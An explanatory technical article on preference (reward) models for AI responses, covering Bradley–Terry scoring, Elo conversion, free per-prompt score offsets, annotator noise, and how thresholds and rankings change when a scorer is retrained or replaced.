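# Comparing scores from separately trained preference models

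## Preference models and the scores they give

A preference model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses. It is trained on records of which of two responses people preferred. Much of the literature calls it a reward model, because its best-known use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers also use preference models to select training data and to compare versions of a system. The scores have no natural unit, and two separately trained preference models can give the same response quite different scores. Anyone who replaces one preference model with another therefore has to work out how the change affects rankings, cut-offs and grades based on the old scores.

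### From comparisons to scores

A preference model is trained on pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The prompt is the text a person sends to the system, such as a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation so far. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models built at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. In a separate task they tried to provoke the system and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. Crowdworkers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest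 as either-or choices. People often disagree about such choices. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

To train a preference model on comparisons, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training uses pairs of responses, but the finished model needs only a prompt and one response to produce a score.

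The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of people preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score *r* is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

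The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, often written σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>). It depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 73%, of annotators would choose A. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same prediction because the difference is still 1.

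Training pushes the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison the model incurs a loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. If 100 annotators judge this pair, the average loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals the share who chose A. The best-fitting difference is about 1.0 if 73 chose A and about 2.2 if 90 did. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Real datasets have far fewer labels per pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), for example, used three to five annotators per pair. A preference model therefore has to estimate most of these frequencies from how people chose between other, similar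 responses.

Bai and colleagues checked predictions like this 73% by grouping pairs by score difference and counting how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the counts followed the formula closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, because people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the formula implied. This is good evidence for the formula on conversations like those in the training data, and the researchers limited their confidence to such conversations. The Bradley–Terry assumption is still a simplification. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and real disagreement about values, and a single number per response cannot represent all of that.

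### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-*n* selection. A language model writes *n* responses to one prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 responses. This procedure does not change the language model. If the developer instead trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions of it have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

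In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons and trains a preference model on them. The language model then repeatedly writes responses, the preference model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example of a run with 512 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and 100,000 batches, which requires about 400 million scores. Developers still train models this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a preference model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and treats its score as a stand-in for the quality of a response.

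A filter removes examples that score below a threshold from a dataset before training, and a gate withholds responses that score below a threshold from users. The data-preparation toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026) includes a filter, with a threshold of 0.7 in its sample configuration. When the toolkit prepares pairs for preference training, the better response must score above the threshold and the worse one below it.

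Developers also use scores to compare whole systems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. For each new version, Meta had the old and new systems answer the same prompts and calculated the win rate, which is how often the new answer got the higher score. Before the public launch, new versions had win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% over their predecessors. Human annotators comparing the same versions also preferred the new one, but by a smaller margin, choosing it 50.2% to 52.5% of the time.

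Best-of-*n* selection requires only the order of scores within one prompt, but a filter or gate with a single threshold requires a score of, say, 2.0 to mean roughly the same thing for a poem request as for a tax question.

### Elo ratings and the 174-point conversion

Results from comparing systems often appear as Elo ratings, a scale that chess players will know. Each player, or here each AI system, has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

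$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two systems at once, recorded which system's reply the workers preferred at each turn, and fitted ratings for their systems to the resulting win rates. A 400-point lead in these ratings means odds of ten to one that workers will prefer the higher-rated system's reply.

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with 10 in place of *e* and a divisor of 400. The two give the same probability when

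$$10^{\Delta E/400} = e^{\Delta r}, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta E = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta r \approx 174\,\Delta r$$

since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303. Bai and colleagues give the same factor of 174. (Their printed win-rate formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which matters to anyone copying it into code.)

| Score difference | Odds for the higher score | Implied preference | Elo difference |
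|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 521 |

The rate at which people prefer one set of replies to another can also be converted into a score difference. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose an assistant's replies, and crowdworkers preferred the trained system's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. That rate corresponds to a lead of about 49 Elo points, or 0.28 score points.

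The factor of 174 applies to a single pair of responses and can mislead when applied to averages. Suppose a new system scores 3 points higher than the old one on half the prompts and 1 point lower on the other half. Its average lead is 1 point, which corresponds to 73% and 174 Elo in the table. But the implied preference is 95% on the first half and 27% on the second, which averages to 61%, or about 78 Elo. A win rate that only counts which response scored higher would be 50%. All three figures come from the same scores, so anyone comparing two systems needs to state which one they are reporting.

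### Other kinds of scorer

Some scoring models learn from ratings instead of preferences. Annotators grade each response by itself on a fixed scale, and the model learns to predict the grade. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained both kinds of model on the same prompts and responses. For the rating-trained kind, annotators had graded helpfulness from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and training minimised the squared error between predicted and actual grades. The best rating-trained model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer puts the better of two responses first, and the best preference model trained from scratch scored almost the same, 92.7.

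The rating-trained model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where each grade has a stated meaning. The team's best-performing preference model, which started from a rating-trained one, gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.654. A score of 2.0 is therefore the midpoint of the first scale but close to the top of the second model's range. But ratings are coarse. Among pairs whose two responses received the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

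A third option is to ask a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the usual forms: the judge grades one response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10, picks the better of two, or ranks a whole list. The filter in *CuratorKIT* averages a judge's grades for qualities such as honesty and depth. Some developers train a language model specifically to write a critique and then a score based on it, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Papers generally call these generative reward models. According to Lambert, they still tend to trail conventional reward models on tests of scoring accuracy.

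Labels for scorers do not always show what the scorers were trained on. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts them into prompted judges, generative reward models and "scalar" models, which map a response to one number. Its scalar group includes ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings. This grouping is harmless for someone who only wants to know which response is better, but less so for someone who wants to set a threshold.

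Sources disagree about whether Bradley–Terry scores can be used with an absolute threshold. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns scorers for generated images, describes models built on the Bradley–Terry assumption as giving absolute assessments of quality that suit thresholding and filtering. Wang and colleagues hold that only rating-trained scores suit an absolute threshold, and that Bradley–Terry scores support only relative selection, such as keeping the best of ten responses to one prompt. A preference model can score a response without seeing a rival, but nothing in the training loss makes that score comparable with one given to a response to another prompt. The first position seems to conflate these two properties.

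### When the scorer changes

A team might require every response to score at least 2.0 before it goes out. If the team then retrains its preference model on newer comparisons, it has to decide what the new minimum should be. Keeping it at 2.0 may not keep the same standard, because the new model might score nearly every response above 2.0, or almost none.

This problem could have arisen in Meta's chat project, where Nie and colleagues trained successive preference models as new batches of comparisons arrived, four of them between September and December 2024. Their rejection sampling kept the best response to a prompt only if its score reached a preset threshold. They also found that scores were not comparable across prompts and often reflected things like length and the number of turns in the conversation.

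The later models also preferred different responses in some pairs, rather than just scoring on a different scale from the earlier models. On the December batch of ordinary chat comparisons, the September model gave the higher score to the response annotators had chosen 57.5% of the time. The December model, whose training data included that batch, did so 74.2% of the time. The two models must therefore have disagreed about which response was better in at least one pair in six, and adjusting the threshold cannot remove that disagreement.

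What the team needs depends on whether it wants to keep a ranking, a threshold or a certification level. Keeping a ranking means that a system that came out ahead of another under the old scorer can still be described as better. To keep a threshold, the team must first decide whether the old cutoff of 2.0 was meant to accept a certain share of responses or to guarantee a certain quality, and then find the score on the new scorer that does the same. A certification level is a named grade for a whole system, awarded on a condition such as "95% of responses to a fixed set of prompts score at least 2.0". If the team has awarded one, it has to determine whether a system certified under the old scorer still holds its grade, and whether a system tested with the new scorer will have met the same standard.

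## What comparison data fix about a score and what they leave free

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine how far apart those responses' scores should be, but not the prompt offset, a constant that raises or lowers all of a prompt's scores together. They determine the score unit (how much preference one point represents) only relative to how consistently the annotators chose. Two preference models can therefore fit the same choices equally well and still disagree about which responses pass a threshold.

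### One free constant per prompt

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be any function of the prompt alone. Adding *c*(*x*) to every score gives a new scorer, *r*′. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,A)-r'(x,B) = [r(x,A)+c(x)]-[r(x,B)+c(x)] = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r'(x,A)-r'(x,B)\big) = -\ln\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

The constant cancels in the first line, so the loss in the second line is the same for both scorers. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes this result as a formal proposition. Because *c* can differ for every prompt, a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants free. Lambert gives a narrower rule, in which the same constant is added to every score. Someone who knew only that rule might mistakenly try to line up two preference models' scores by subtracting a single number.

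Asking annotators to rank many responses instead of two does not determine *c*(*x*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models directly on comparisons, proves this for rankings of any length. Adding *c*(*x*) to the scores multiplies every response's strength by the same factor, *e*<sup>*c*(*x*)</sup>, which cancels from the probability of each ranking.

Suppose scorer A gives 2.0 and 1.0 to two responses on prompt 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 to two responses on prompt 2. Scorer B's scores for the same responses are 3 lower on prompt 1 and 4 higher on prompt 2.

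| Response | Scorer A | Scorer B | Passes 0.8 under A | Passes 0.8 under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 2.0 | −1.0 | Yes | No |
| Prompt 1, worse | 1.0 | −2.0 | Yes | No |
| Prompt 2, better | 0.5 | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| Prompt 2, worse | −0.5 | 3.5 | No | Yes |

Both scorers imply that 73% of annotators would choose the better response on each prompt, but with a threshold of 0.8, each scorer accepts the responses the other rejects. Changing scorer B's threshold would not fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the responses to prompt 1 also accepts those to prompt 2. The pass rate is 50% under both scorers, so a team that checked only the pass rate would not notice the difference.

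### The score unit depends on annotator noise

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a simple picture of annotation. Every response has a true quality, *q*. Each annotator perceives that quality with some personal error and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, then

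$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{b}\right)$$

where *b* is the typical size of the errors. Training can recover only the whole fraction, so the score difference is the quality difference measured in units of annotator noise.

Suppose one panel prefers the better of two responses 73% of the time, and a second panel, perhaps working faster or with vaguer instructions, prefers it only 62% of the time. The best-fitting score difference is about 1.0 for the first panel but ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, for the second, which is about half as large for the same two responses.

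If the second panel were noisier by the same factor on every pair, roughly doubling its score differences would correct for this. But the formula assumes a single noise level for all prompts, and real annotators may agree more readily about arithmetic than about poems. One point would then represent a smaller difference in quality on arithmetic prompts than on poems, and no single multiplier could correct for that.

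A panel's accuracy does not determine its noise level either, because accuracy also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Sun and colleagues work out a case in which the true qualities of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the spread of qualities equals the noise level *b*, and 77.8% if the spread is twice *b*. Halving the noise level has the same effect on accuracy as doubling the spread of qualities.

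### Why noiseless choices reveal only order

If annotators always choose the better response, the formula has no finite best-fitting gap between the two scores. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at 1 point to 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty against large scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 1, and we can't tell from unanimous choices which spacing is right.

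Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of different kinds would determine about a reward function. In their setup, an agent moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step, and people compare whole runs by their total reward. The setup can be applied to language models by treating the prompt as the starting state and the response as the run that follows.

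If choices follow the logistic formula at a known noise level, comparisons of complete runs determine the total rewards up to a single additive constant. If people also compare fragments of runs, the comparisons determine that constant too, because an empty fragment has a total reward of zero. Noiseless choices determine much less about the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by any positive number never changes these choices. In some environments, neither does any other change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero.

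Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones about the size of the gap between two scores. A gap is probably small if people choose A over B only slightly more than half the time, and large if they choose A 95% of the time. Without noise, they would choose A every time in both cases. Noiseless choices could still reveal the spacing between scores if people chose between gambles, such as a guaranteed good response and an even chance of an excellent or a poor one.

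Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with people judging each pair many times. Both conditions limit how far it applies to real preference models. The form of the noise matters because a different formula changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Under the logistic formula, the gap that produces 99% agreement is 4.6 times the gap that produces 73%. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's older model, it would be 3.8 times. Two scorers fitted to identical choices under these two formulas would therefore space the responses differently, and changing the unit would not make their scores match.

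The other difference is which comparisons people make. The theorem has a single constant because its comparisons include runs with different starting states, whereas annotators of language-model responses usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Without comparisons that link the prompts, each prompt has its own constant.

### What more data can achieve

Sun and colleagues address the practical difficulty of estimating scores from limited data. One ranking of 130 chatbots used more than 1.7 million human comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too little data for any method to estimate a separate score for every response.

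Preference models avoid this by computing scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues assume that the true score depends only on an embedding, a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and varies smoothly with those numbers. They prove that a suitable neural network's predicted preference probabilities then approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided training gets close enough to the best fit. Its score differences therefore approach the true differences across most of the range of embeddings. They summarise this as convergence to the true score up to an additive constant.

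This does not contradict the proof that each prompt has one free constant. Their framework allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which tie the prompts' scores together. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, that prompt's constant still cancels, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

The theorem also gives weaker guarantees for large score differences, because small errors in a probability close to 0 or 1 become large errors in the score. Raising a predicted preference from 73% to 74% changes the score difference by 0.05, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

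They also argue for comparisons across prompts, though for a reason unrelated to offsets. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt, so annotators should find the better one more easily. Their proof assumes that annotators' accuracy depends only on the size of the quality gap, which seems optimistic when the responses are as different as a poem and tax advice. Still, such comparisons would supply the information about offsets that ordinary preference data lack.

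### When order is enough

A developer who only wants to pick good responses may not need accurate gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argue that for this purpose the scores only need to put responses in the right order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true score is enough. They use this to justify an alternative to Bradley–Terry training, in which an ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. This score reflects a response's chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, so its meaning depends on which alternatives were in the dataset.

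The argument is sound for best-of-*n* selection, but using a threshold also requires the scorer to order responses to different prompts correctly. If it did, some new cut-off would accept the same responses as the old one. Sun and colleagues include order across prompts in their definition of correct order, but comparisons within prompts cannot guarantee it. Predicting win rates also requires accurate gaps between scores.

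The order of the scores also does not determine the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer maximises the average score minus a multiple of the drift, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. The language model then drifts further, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that prompt offsets, by contrast, do not change the best attainable language model, because an offset adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt.

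### How ratings and training settle the offset

Human panel ratings constrain a model's scores much more than comparisons do. Suppose people grade two responses 3 and 2, and the model scores them 2.0 and 1.0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the comparison loss unchanged but cuts the average squared error against the grades from 1 to 0.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the general case as a sum of two parts. For *n* responses to one prompt, with scores *r*<sub>j</sub>, grades *h*<sub>j</sub> and errors *e*<sub>j</sub> = *r*<sub>j</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>,

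$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

where a bar marks an average over the prompt's responses. An offset has no effect on the first part. The second part is smallest when the average score equals the average grade, so the grades determine where each prompt's scores should sit.

Even on a bounded scale, comparisons can leave the overall level of the scores free. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every grade on a fixed scale and can learn from comparisons alone. Moving both responses up one grade does not change the probability that one outranks the other, provided neither reaches the end of the scale. The researchers therefore add labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" that tie parts of the scale to stated levels of quality.

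A preference model trained only on comparisons still gives each response a specific score, so something other than the annotators' choices must determine its offsets. In each training step, the comparison loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts. If every score were a separate adjustable number, the average of the two would stay at its starting value. But a neural network computes all its scores from the same weights, so a change that separates one pair also moves the scores of other responses.

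Suppose a model learns that annotators tend to prefer responses with worked examples. Responses to mathematics prompts contain more worked examples than responses to greetings, so their scores will probably be higher on average, even though no annotator compared the two kinds of response. The starting weights and the length of training also affect the result. So does weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because it favours some equally well-fitting models over others.

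Developers can also choose a convention for the offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine five preference models by methods such as taking the median or the lowest score. Free offsets make these combinations meaningless. In the earlier example, scorer B's score is the lower one for both responses to prompt 1, simply because of the −3. The researchers therefore added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum:

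$$L = -\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}) + \eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}}+r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

with *η* a small positive number. If the scores could move freely, the penalty would bring both scorers in the example to 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts. They would then agree, but only because of a convention. A pair of excellent responses to one prompt and a pair of poor responses to another would both end up centred on zero, so a threshold would still not separate good responses from bad ones.

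### How large the offsets are in practice

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied what happens when developers use scores to select responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Their main analysis used six published scorers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. They ran the scorers on two datasets in which people had graded helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, with two responses each and grades based on several annotators. They also took 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer, with four responses each and one annotator per response.

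They measured the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the prompts' average scores. A share near zero means that responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts. In the earlier example, the share is 69% for scorer A's four scores and 97% for scorer B's, although both scorers imply the same preferences.

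| Scorer | Learned from | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Human grades | – | −0.01 | 0.26 |

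On HelpSteer2, the models' six shares range from 0.34 to 0.64, while the share for human grades is about zero (95% interval −0.11 to 0.10; the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance). A larger set of 10,160 HelpSteer2 training prompts gave 0.02 for human grades, so the near-zero result is not due to the validation set's small size. Some of the models' variation comes from long conversations: on prompts with a single user message, their shares were lower, at 0.28 to 0.45, but still well above the human share.

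The scorers trained on ratings have large shares too, which is surprising if one expects ratings to fix the offset. But the published models also differ in their training data and starting models, so the researchers trained their own versions from two small language models. They used the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs for both methods and repeated each run with five random seeds.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average HelpSteer2 share was 0.54 with comparison training and 0.33 with rating training. Among the comparison-trained versions, the share ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 when only the seed changed. Their average fell to 0.41 when they were trained with the settings tuned for ratings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two methods were closer, at 0.43 for comparison training and 0.35 for rating training, and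 their ranges overlapped. Rating training thus reduced the share but left it far above zero on prompts outside the training set.

### Why a large share does not show that the offsets are wrong

Some prompts get better responses than others, and a good scorer should reflect that. Differences between prompts account for a 0.26 share of the variation in people's grades on HelpSteer. Only one person graded each response, so random disagreement probably makes this share lower than it should be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's corrected estimates run from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single grade. The upper end of that range overlaps with the scorers' own shares. The near-zero share on HelpSteer2 may also partly reflect how people graded, because the two datasets differ in their responses, annotators and grading procedures.

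The share also depends on the spacing of the scores. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge on HelpSteer2, the share was 0.32 for the original scores and 0.46 when each score was replaced by its rank. Ranking doesn't change the order, so both versions would select the same top 30% of responses. The share measures only the size of the differences between prompts, so shuffling the prompts' average scores at random would leave it unchanged but make any single threshold much less useful.

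More direct evidence suggests that the offsets are partly informative. For HelpSteer, the researchers averaged each scorer's scores over half of a prompt's responses and the human grades over the other half. Across prompts, the two averages correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 for the six scorers. Human grades on the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the scorers captured a good part of the real difference between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score would discard that information. On HelpSteer2, where people's grades show almost no consistent difference between prompts, the same test gave correlations close to zero.

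Other differences between prompts look more like errors. The researchers split the single-message HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and compared 17 scorers on the two halves. Every scorer gave responses to the longer prompts lower scores on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human grades differed by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. For 10 of the 17 scorers, the drop was clearly larger than the difference in human grades. A fixed threshold on any of these 10 would be stricter with long prompts, without support from the human grades.

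### Which operations an offset affects

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test, under which missing information is harmless for a given use if every scorer that fits the data equally well would lead to the same result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list how a prompt offset affects six common operations. The last column of the table adds the effect of a change of unit, which multiplies every score by the same positive number.

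| Operation | Effect of a prompt offset | Effect of a change of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two responses to one prompt | None | Same winner, but a different implied preference |
| Pick the best of *n* responses to one prompt | None | None |
| Compare two systems on the same prompts with one scorer | None | Same winner, but a different average lead |
| Rank systems by average score on identical prompts | Cancels out | Same ranking |
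| Keep the top fraction of responses across prompts | Changes which responses remain | None |
| Accept responses above one threshold | Changes which responses pass and their quality | Changes which responses pass, unless the threshold changes too |

The fourth row holds only if every system answers the same prompts. Suppose one system answers only prompt 1 from the earlier example and another answers only prompt 2. Their average scores are 1.5 and 0 under scorer A, so the first system ranks higher. The averages are −1.5 and 4.0 under scorer B, so the second ranks higher. The comparison data support neither ranking, because no annotator compared a response to prompt 1 with a response to prompt 2.

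## Checking whether a ranking carries over to another scorer

A team that replaces its scorer may want to keep a ranking of the responses to one prompt, of responses pooled from many prompts, or of systems by average score. Two scorers can produce identical rankings of one kind and opposite rankings of another, so the team has to check the kind it uses.

### What each ranking requires

A ranking of responses to a single prompt carries over if both scorers put those responses in the same order. The two scorers can space the scores differently, and the difference can vary by prompt. A ranking that pools responses to different prompts carries over only if the scorers also order responses the same way across prompts, so a single increasing function must convert all the old scores into the new ones.

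A ranking of systems by average score depends on the size of score differences as well as their direction. If every system answers the same prompts, the ranking is certain to carry over when the new score *r*′ and the old score *r* satisfy

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + c(x), \qquad a > 0$$

Neither the prompt offsets *c*(*x*) nor the change of unit *a* affects which system leads.

| Ranking | What the scorers must share | What can differ |
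|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | The order of that prompt's responses | Prompt offsets and the spacing of scores |
| Responses pooled over prompts | One order for all the responses together | The spacing of scores |
| Systems by average score on the same prompts | The relative sizes of score differences | Prompt offsets and the score unit |

Two scorers can rank systems the same way and still disagree on pooled responses. Scorers A and B in the earlier example differ only in their prompt offsets, so they rank any two systems the same way on those prompts, but they accept opposite responses at a threshold of 0.8.

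### How two systems can swap places

Agreement on pooled responses does not guarantee agreement on how systems rank either. Suppose systems S and T each answer two prompts, and two scorers grade the answers.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer, system S | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| First scorer, system T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second scorer, system S | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second scorer, system T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

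Both scorers put T ahead on prompt 1 and S ahead on prompt 2, and both rank the four pooled responses in the same order. But on average, S leads by 2.0 to 1.5 under the first scorer, and T leads by 1.5 to 1.0 under the second. The scorers differ only in the size of S's lead on prompt 2, which is 2.5 points under the first and 0.5 under the second. They still disagree after the scores are converted to implied preferences, with S's average chance of winning at 55% under the first scorer and 40% under the second.

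Preference training also determines large score gaps least precisely, so a reversal like this could easily happen between two preference models trained on the same comparisons.

Counting wins avoids the problem. Each system wins one prompt under both scorers, so the result is a tie. More generally, two scorers that rank the responses to each prompt in the same order always produce the same win counts.

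However, a win count ignores how much better the winning response was. If S's answer to prompt 2 is excellent and its answer to prompt 1 is only slightly worse than T's, most people would probably want S to rank higher. Win counts can also fail to produce a ranking of three or more systems. If the orders on three prompts are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. A team that ranks systems by average score should therefore report win counts alongside the averages. If the two methods rank the systems differently, the ranking by average score depends on the sizes of the gaps and is more likely to change with the scorer.

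### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is pair disagreement, the share of response pairs that the two scorers put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, contains the same information. If the scorers put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = 1-2d$$

where *d* is the pair disagreement. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the scorers agree on 75% of pairs, a reading that *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on rewards computed from camera images, also gives. Spearman's correlation compares the items' ranks instead and, as *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) notes, penalises large changes of rank more heavily.

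Ties need separate treatment, especially for language-model judges that give whole-number grades. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports two agreement figures. One covers only untied pairs, and the other counts each tie as half right because a developer would have to break it at random.

A team can then run the check in four steps:

1. Collect an anchor set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses for both scorers to score. Include several responses per prompt, as similar in quality as the ones the team chooses between in practice.
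2. Score every response with both scorers. Calculate pair disagreement and rank correlation within each prompt, then average over prompts.
3. Retrain the old scorer on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed, and measure how far it disagrees with the original.
4. If the team uses a pooled ranking, compare which responses each scorer places in the top fraction. If it ranks systems, rank them under both scorers.

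With 500 prompts and one pair per prompt, a measured disagreement of 16% has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 19%. When each prompt has more than two responses, pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the interval has to be computed by resampling whole prompts.

### How much retraining changes the order

Step 3 needs the retrained model because retraining changes the ranking even when the recipe stays the same. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained scorers with 1.7 billion parameters, the retrained versions ordered 15% to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently from the originals (a Kendall's tau of about 0.62 to 0.70). A replacement scorer that disagrees with the old one on 17% of pairs has therefore changed the order no more than a retrain would, while one that disagrees on 30% has changed it substantially.

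These figures come from a small model and a small dataset, so a team with a larger model or more data should measure its own. A high figure is also a reason to doubt the old ranking, since a different random seed would have changed much of it.

A ranking that carries over within prompts may not carry over when responses from all prompts are pooled. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of their scorer to match each prompt's average human grade, and another to match those averages after shuffling them between prompts. The two versions disagreed on 16% of within-prompt pairs, about as often as two retrains. But 27% to 34% of the responses in one version's top 30% of the pool were missing from the other's. People had given average grades of 2.83 to 2.98 to the responses that were only in the shuffled version's top 30%, and 3.06 to 3.27 to those that were only in the other version's.

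Small changes in order can also have a large effect on best-of-*n* selection, because the best few responses often have similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five preference models from each. For the two tasks that used human comparisons, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 0.8 percentage points at every model size. Yet two preference models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed far more often than chance. Agreement fell after a language model had been trained against one of the preference models. It was higher between preference models that shared a pretraining seed, so repeating only the last stage of training probably understates how much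 the order could vary.

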